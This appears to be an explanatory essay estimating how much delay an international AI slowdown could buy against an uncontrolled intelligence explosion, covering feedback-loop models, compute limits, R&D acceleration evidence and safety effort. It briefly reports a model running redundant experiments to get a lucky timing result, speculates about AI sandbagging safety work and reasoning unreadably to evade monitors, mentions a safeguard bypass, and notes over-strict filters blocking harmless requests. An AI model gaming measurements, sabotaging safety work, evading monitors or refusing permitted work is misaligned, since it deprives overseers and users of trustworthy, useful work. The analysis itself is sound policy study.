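# Slowing AI development by international agreement: how much delay it could buy compared with an uncontrolled intelligence explosion

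## The intelligence explosion that a slowdown is meant to prevent

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. None has happened yet. Some researchers expect one within a few years and think AI could then go from the level of human experts to far beyond it in about a year. Several of them want governments to agree to slow that transition so that it takes a decade or more.

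*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes one such agreement. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

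The deal's estimated delay is therefore ten years. This estimate is reliable only if the earlier of the two dates is, and that date depends on how fast AI would advance without any agreement or rule to restrain it. Researchers disagree considerably about this. Some doubt that progress would accelerate for long. Others think it would, but their estimates of how long the acceleration would take differ by years.

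### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. They can also make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get more capability from the same compute. Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic progress to get effective compute.

Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of training work a month, and its researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with half the computation. The chips can now do what previously took 200 units, so the company's effective compute has doubled without any new chips. If it also triples its stock of chips, effective compute rises to 600. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency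 about every 4.5 months. At that pace, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips would grow sixteenfold in a year and a half.

People still direct most of the research behind those gains. The feedback loop starts when AI systems take over that work. A company runs many copies of its best model as researchers, which write code, run experiments and find better methods. The company can then use those methods to run more copies on the same chips or train smarter models, and this larger or better workforce does the next round of research.

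The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimate its size from the output of OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A model uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, which may not be true of the first ones.

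Engineers have long run a similar loop by using computers to design better chips. But a better chip takes years to reach a data centre because someone has to build the factory, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once. Most of the literature therefore deals with an explosion that runs on software alone, with the number of chips held constant.

### When the loop accelerates

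A feedback loop need not speed up. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and if it gets harder faster than the workforce grows, progress slows down even with millions of AI researchers. The standard model, which Chan and colleagues borrow from the economics of innovation, sets the two forces against each other:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much more research gets done when labour grows, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles E, because the same chips now supply twice as much labour. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the output required for the next doubling rises by a factor of 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger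 than β, usually written r = λ/β > 1.

A small difference between the exponents has a large effect. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the explosion dies out. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from a 2025 study of three subfields of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 3.4, and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

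The model can't hold indefinitely, because the series would then fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months. Physical limits rule that out, so r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

The inputs are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields reach well below 1. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field. Their data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to the added compute, in which case r would be lower with compute held fixed. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out the large gains that developers have made after a model's initial training.

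In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring all progress with a single number. The standard model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency (how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any researchers. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

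Tadepalli puts the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. This figure largely reflects uncertainty, and Tadepalli presents it that way. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress explodes, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth do, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which sceptics see as the main obstacle to an explosion.

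### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

AI researchers learn mostly by training models with new methods and checking whether the models improve, which requires chips. If a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI systems but has the same chips, each AI system gets a thousandth as much compute for experiments. If ideas are useless until they are tested, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

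Even forecasters who expect an explosion accept much of this. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine AI that makes the coding in AI research about a hundred times faster. They think overall progress would become only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret the results and choose the next experiments.

The strict version of the objection depends on how large experiments must be, which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined in 2025. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not help in that case, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but make the frontier model more powerful by the same factor, so the experiments relevant to it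 grow to match.

The argument depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Sometimes they can, as researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce might improve these predictions. But the value of some improvements becomes clear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so a laboratory limited to small tests might have underrated it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that settling the question would require more data, which seems right.

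A different reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project built its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) around this idea. It tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding matters less in the model as experimental compute runs short, but better taste keeps raising the value of each experiment. If taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce, the modelled explosion happens even with a fixed supply of chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to kinds of research that use less compute. Both replies are plausible, but there is little data yet to support either.

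Developers could run short of compute for running the AI researchers and training the next model, as well as for experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. A large training run also takes three months or more at present, which is hard to reconcile with making a year's progress in five weeks. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues do not know how much either would help.

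All of these arguments hold the number of chips constant, but on the uncontrolled path companies would keep building data centres. Progress could therefore be very fast even if the software loop fell slightly short of sustaining itself.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI has begun, at least at one company. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A rising share does not by itself mean faster progress, and until recently outsiders had little evidence about the pace of progress inside a laboratory.

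The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length.

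The estimated doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

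Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People tend to be poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a less subjective estimate from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, that implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

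Estimates differ on how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster, because research also depends on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, or roughly fortyfold. A twelvefold productivity gain with a doubled pace of progress would fall between these two estimates. If the twelvefold figure is right, that is mild evidence that compute limits research less than Anthropic supposed.

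None of this amounts to an explosion yet. Good tools can double a company's pace once, after which it stays there. For an explosion, AI has to keep raising the pace without more people or chips. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached that threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close. METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. Its researchers said they were not confident in this result, and they had changed their minds about these limits several times as Anthropic showed them more information.

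### How long the transition would take

For an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, forecasters usually estimate separately when AI will be able to automate AI research, or at least the coding in it, and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

The best-known estimate of the second part comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would surpass the best human coders in March 2027. They then estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI or extra chips, and shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI.

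| Milestone | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone (median) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | Projected date (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 4 | 5x | March 2027 |
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 19 | 25x | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 95 | 250x | November 2027 |
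| Superintelligence | – | 2,000x | April 2028 |

This compresses more than a century of human research into about a year. The individual numbers are mostly judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland later stressed in a disclaimer. Their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years for the 95-year step, and from June 2027 to some time after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. "About a year" is therefore the middle of a range that includes both three months and longer than anyone now working on the problem will live.

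The project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the model built on research taste. In its simulations, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence ranges from one that takes a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. With Lifland's settings, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a 26% chance that the transition takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips. Lifland is not known for playing down the risk, yet these estimates still leave a 40% chance that the transition takes more than three years or stalls.

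Earlier in 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, another research group, had taken a different approach, modelling an explosion mainly from the trend in how efficiently AI reaches a fixed level of performance. The 17-month calculation above relies on the same kind of trend. It starts from full automation of research, which comes later than automated coding, and ends when progress reaches ten times today's pace, at which point AI may or may not be superintelligent.

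Forecasts of when an intelligence explosion would start have shifted in both directions. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less speed-up from partial automation. Three months later they partly reversed that change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the end of July 2026, his median for full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

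Some models give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for relying too heavily on the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Changing one assumption about that trend moves that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model puts near-complete automation of AI R&D at about 2032, after the year in which *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving without a deal. But the simpler model dates from February, before the evidence from inside Anthropic, which points towards earlier dates.

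The 2030 date in *AI 2040* is therefore a reasonable but uncertain central guess for someone who shares Kokotajlo's view. If automated coding arrived in mid 2028, Lifland's odds would imply a 30% chance of superintelligence before mid 2029 and a 40% chance that it came after mid 2031 or not at all. If the uncontrolled path would have led to superintelligence in 2033 rather than 2030, a deal that held until 2040 would delay it by seven years instead of ten.

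## What counts as delay and how it is measured

The claim that an agreement delays superintelligence by ten years compares the date it arrives under the agreement with the date it would have arrived without one, and only one of these can ever happen. People who argue about slowdowns often make different assumptions about what would happen without an agreement, so they can disagree about the size of a delay even when they agree on everything the agreement would do.

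### Three baselines

*AI 2040* compares its deal with the uncontrolled path, on which superintelligence arrives in 2030.

In everyday speech, though, slowing down means going slower than now. That suggests a different baseline, in which AI keeps improving at today's pace and the feedback loop never speeds it up. Superintelligence could then be decades away. The 118 years of human research in the *AI 2027* forecast would take about 60 years at twice the unaided pace, or fewer with the extra chips that the forecast leaves out. Even so, a deal under which superintelligence arrived in 2040 could be a large acceleration against this baseline.

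In the remaining baseline, AI takes over research, but bottlenecks such as a shortage of compute for experiments prevent an explosion. Progress might still be faster than it is today, but superintelligence would arrive after 2030 even without an agreement.

Suppose a policy holds back superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the delay is ten years. If bottlenecks would have held it back until 2037 anyway, the same policy delays it by only three years. If they would have held it back until 2045, a policy that expires in 2040 causes no delay, but enforcing it still costs money. Someone who thinks 2030 and 2037 are equally likely should expect a delay of either ten years or three, which averages six and a half.

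No later measurement could settle which baseline was right, because if governments sign the agreement, the uncontrolled path never happens. Forecasters usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by extending the earlier trend, but an intelligence explosion would break from that trend. Even the years before the agreement would be poor evidence, because developers who expected limits in 2029 might rush to finish a large training run in 2028, or decide not to order chips they could not use. If superintelligence then arrived in 2040, supporters could say the agreement had delayed it by ten years, and sceptics could say it would have taken until 2040 anyway.

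A policy can be designed to depend less on the baseline. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, has suggested slowing down only if the transition to superintelligence looks likely to be fast. Overseers would watch how much AI was speeding up research, forecast the next milestones and slow progress just enough to keep at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human experts. They would still need forecasts, but they could make them closer to the time, with much better evidence than anyone has now.

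### Calendar delay and transition time

Greenblatt's rule sets a minimum transition time, which is the time from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. The ten years in *AI 2040* are a calendar delay, which is how much later the world reaches a milestone under a slowdown than it would have otherwise.

A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that on the uncontrolled path AI can automate research in 2029 and superintelligence follows in 2030. Governments could halt AI development for ten years starting in 2027 and then lift all limits, or they could do nothing until 2029 and then spread the step from automated research to superintelligence over six years.

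| | AI can automate AI research | Superintelligence | Calendar delay | Transition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled path | 2029 | 2030 | – | 1 year |
| Ten-year halt from 2027 | 2039 | 2040 | 10 years | 1 year |
| Slow transition from 2029 | 2029 | 2035 | 5 years | 6 years |

The halt produces twice the calendar delay, but in 2039 people face the same one-year rush they would have faced in 2029. The rush could be shorter if chips have piled up in the meantime.

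The announced length of a pause can also differ from the calendar delay it causes. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate held later that year, reports that most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have caused little or no delay. Some debaters preferred a "surgical" pause, timed to begin just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study.

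Transition time is an imperfect measure too, because it ignores how progress is spread over the transition. AI could hardly improve for five and a half years of a six-year transition and make most of its progress in the other six months. Transition time also depends on the chosen starting point. A forecaster who starts counting from automated coding rather than full automation of research will report a longer transition for the same course of events.

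### Delayed release and delayed development

Calendar delay always refers to a milestone, and in 2026 commentators sometimes confused the release of a model with its development.

Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead gave it to companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

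On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse. Selected partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

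The US order restricted who could use two finished Anthropic models, whereas AI safety experts had long called for a pause in development. A few hours after the order, Albergotti (2026) nonetheless wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause these experts wanted might finally have happened.

The public waited months for access to a model of this class and then lost that access for 19 days. There is much less evidence of a delay in development. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally while withholding it from the public. Two months after the April announcement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a more capable successor whose abilities were on the expected trend.

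The June order could have caused more delay because it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 30% to 70% of the staff. Arel argues, with low confidence, that the order slowed the company's research and used up part of a lead over rivals that may be only months. Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 4* (2026), agrees that Anthropic probably slowed somewhat for a while, since it had to build its next model with weaker tools. But he quotes a report by the commentator Andrew Curran that a still more capable Mythos had already finished training by late June. Curran thought that shutting the public out might speed up development slightly by freeing resources.

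The loss was probably small. Arel cites an estimate by Greenblatt that Mythos made Anthropic's research 1.55 times as fast. At that rate, if the entire staff had worked without AI for the 19 days, they would have lost about a week of progress. If the gain was fourfold, as Anthropic employees informally estimated, they would have lost two weeks. But staff still had Claude Opus 4.8, an older but capable model, so the loss was more likely a few days. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents the next version.

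Limits on release may do more to slow other companies, because they keep those companies from using the model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters that detect attempts to use it for frontier AI development, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips, because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. It was unsure how serious the risk was. The government's intervention also affected OpenAI. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved.

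Governments could enforce a limit on releasing AI models much more easily than a limit on developing them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as davidad, who points out that anyone can see whether a model is publicly available, and that either country could resume releases at once if the other cheated. A limit on development would require intrusive monitoring. But a limit on release would not restrict the use of a model inside the company that built it, which is where an intelligence explosion would take place. It could even encourage companies to reserve their best models for internal use.

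### Rate of progress and lead over rivals

Overseers of a slowdown would need to measure the rate of progress along the way, rather than wait until 2040 to find out whether it was working. The Mythos Preview system card illustrates how imprecise such measurements are. Anthropic used results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks to give each model a single score, using a statistical method that places benchmark difficulty and model ability on one scale. It then divided the slope of its recent models' scores by the slope of its earlier ones. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely.

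An agreement that capped the rate of progress would therefore depend on a number that can more than double when an analyst moves a dividing line. Outsiders can also usually test only the models that companies let them use. If companies stopped releasing models, public scores would stop rising while development continued.

Whether a rate of progress counts as a slowdown also depends on the baseline. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress in an intelligence explosion would be more than ten times as fast as today. An agreement that held it to three times today's pace would be a drastic slowdown compared with that explosion, but a speedup compared with today.

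A lead is the time that rivals would need to catch up, and it limits how long a developer or country can slow down alone. *Pause For Thought* gives the example of Western companies on the verge of building dangerous AI while China is two years behind. The West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. In practice nobody would know exactly how long the lead is or how far away dangerous AI is, so supporters of such a pause suggest being very conservative about both. If the leader pauses for longer than its lead, the extra time changes who builds superintelligence and may not delay it at all.

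A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret during an intelligence explosion. When progress runs at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress as two and a half years does now. That lead can disappear in a day if a rival steals the model. Leads matter less under an agreement that binds all the leading countries, because no participant has to fear that another will openly overtake it. The main lead that still matters is the one over covert projects and countries outside the agreement.

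### Safety effort and safety tax

Safety effort is the amount of useful work that people and AI systems do to make AI safe. Unlike the measures so far, it takes account of what people do with the time.

Greenblatt has roughly estimated how much a slowdown could add to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. On the uncontrolled path, people might have only a few months between the full automation of AI research and the point at which they must hand alignment over to AI systems. During those months, developers might put about 7% of their effort into alignment (with a range of 3% to 20%). A slowdown could add two years and raise that share to about 70%. Developers would then have ten times as long and devote ten times the share of their effort to alignment, so they would do about a hundred times as much alignment work. The multiple falls to 35 if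 they would have spent 20% anyway, and rises to more than 200 if they would have spent 3%.

Greenblatt expects a pause that allowed a hundred times as much safety work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by only something like a third or a half. Some critics doubt that the work would be productive at all, because they think safety research depends on seeing new technology in real use, which a pause would interrupt. Greenblatt answers that the pause would stop only gains in general capability, so companies could keep finding uses for existing models. An intelligence explosion would also interrupt this learning, because models would change faster than people could draw lessons from them.

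Safety effort is also hard to count, since only useful work qualifies. The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After it had finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. A count of experiments would include all of these as effort. If millions of AIs were doing research, people could check only a small fraction of the output, and a system with unintended goals might do poor safety work on purpose.

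The safety tax is the extra money, compute or time needed to build a safer system of the same capability. Today's models mostly reason in text, which lets people and monitoring software look for signs of bad intentions. Future models might reason more efficiently in long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Suppose a model that reasons in text needs three times the compute to match one that does not. A company in a race could hardly use the text-based model without falling behind, but an agreement could ban the unreadable method for everyone and allow more chips to make up the difference. Anthropic has already found the reasoning text of Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

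A high safety tax does not guarantee protection against the danger that matters most, which is a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, and it set the filters so strictly that they blocked many harmless requests. After the June order, it added a filter that stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but interferes more often with ordinary coding. These measures protect against people who misuse the model, but they would do little about a model with unintended goals.

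### Whether five good years can beat ten bad ones

One of Plan A's designers argues that five well-used years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten badly used ones. A slowdown is meant to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it, which might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. Capable AI systems could do this research much faster, so developers should reach such systems early, if they can do so safely, and set them to work on safety. They should study the right kind of AI, because findings about one design may not apply to the next. They must also be able to accept a large safety tax. A ten-year slowdown that stopped at weak models and involved no safety tax could do less good than a five-year one that met these conditions.

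Arithmetic supports the argument. If alignment needs 1,000 years of research at human speed, research has to go 100 times as fast to finish during a ten-year slowdown, and 200 times as fast during a five-year one. Doubling the speed of research therefore makes up for the lost five years. METR researcher Thomas Kwa thinks the difference between good and bad management could be more than tenfold, whereas making a pause ten times as long would take immense political will. Kwa would rather have a one-year pause run by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, than a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI company.

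According to Kwa, much of good management is choosing how capable an AI to use. He illustrates this with invented figures for three models, where each step up in capability doubles the speed of research and multiplies the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe by five. The last two columns of the table show the consequences of doing 40 years' worth of research with each model.

| Model | Speed of research | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
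|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10x | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Middle | 20x | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40x | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

On these figures, a longer pause is valuable because it lets a careful manager do the same work with the weakest model at less than a sixth of the risk. The advantage shrinks if the pause might collapse before the four years are up. But the example suggests that time and good management complement each other, which is easy to miss when comparing a well-managed short pause with a badly managed long one.

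The claim that early work goes to waste is less secure. Plan A's designer gives the example of a long slowdown before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer. They would have spent the added calendar years on systems that the field was about to abandon. But developers now use transformers, and what researchers learn about them may carry over if superintelligence has a similar design. One objection to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* was that theoretical work on alignment has received almost no effort, so nobody knows how far it could get without more advanced AI. If it got nowhere, governments could end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose thought the theoretical work done before capable AI existed had led the field into dead ends, while Daniel Filan replied that some of it had been right.

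The argument also depends on AI becoming very useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. Kwa believes the evidence supports this, since models' research skills have improved faster than their misbehaviour has worsened. One critic replies that today's harmless models are no evidence of how a model able to double the speed of alignment research would behave. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but the more capable Mythos 5 scored slightly worse two months later. Neither could replace the company's own researchers, so the kind of AI this premise is about did not yet exist.

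Some of the value of extra time doesn't depend on how fast research goes. Greenblatt expects a slower transition to make it harder for a small group to seize power, because the public would have time to notice and respond. AI can do little to speed up an election or a court case. Even within research, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available matters when AI systems do most of the alignment work. Kwa accepts that he would be wrong about the importance of management if AI's results were so hard to check that people had to do the safety research themselves. Anyone who expects a pause of fixed length to end in disaster, whatever researchers do, would value a three-year pause three times as highly as a one-year pause.

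The argument is therefore a good reason not to measure a slowdown by calendar delay alone. It does not show that five years are better than ten when both are equally well used. It is also hard for governments to apply, because inspectors can check a date or count chips but have no agreed way to measure useful safety research. The participants in the 2023 debate, who agreed on little else, expected that a workable pause would limit training compute and track chips.

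## How much delay limits on computing power produce

An agreement to slow AI would probably limit compute. Estimating how many years of delay such a limit would produce requires knowing how strongly AI capability depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive the rule that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast.

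The rule holds only if researchers cannot keep finding better algorithms without more compute. The evidence on this is mixed, so a freeze on compute could delay superintelligence by decades or hardly at all.

### METR's time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon, a metric METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each model six times on every task in a set of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert takes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more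 reliable on shorter tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a 50% horizon of about five hours and twenty minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. The horizon measures how long the tasks would take a person, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model can't necessarily do every five-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most real work depends on knowing the project and the people involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

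From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, the rate Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) since 2024. The best models have since become hard to measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it has timed people on five of those. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was still getting harder.

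The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI progresses much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

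### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from the idea that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, here training compute, C, times algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose that 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ%. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts,

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

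They infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

The growth of A comes from the same equation that economists use for the intelligence explosion, with one change. The input, E, is now the compute that researchers use for experiments instead of research labour:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too, with the level of algorithms (A) growing λ/β times as fast as E. If A grows more slowly than that, E^λ/A^β rises and progress speeds up. The reverse happens if A grows faster. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between the actual and steady rates of progress closes within months.

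If training compute and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Everything in front of the growth rate of compute is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to it.

Ten doublings would take AI from a time horizon of one hour to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At seven months per doubling, this takes 70 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 140 months, a delay of 70 months, or almost six years. At the current pace of about three months per doubling, halving compute growth would cause a delay of only 30 months.

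If compute quadruples every year, halving its growth rate means that it doubles every year instead. A one-off cut in the amount of compute does less. If governments scrapped nine tenths of all AI chips and then let growth resume at fourfold a year, compute would recover in about 20 months, and the formula gives a lasting delay of the same length.

### The evidence and the forecast

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The researchers measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated Qwen's from its scores on other benchmarks.

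If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with the same slope for both families. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is not the most efficient use of compute at every size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. γ is estimated at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times if the algorithms stay the same. But two families are not much evidence, the line flattens somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

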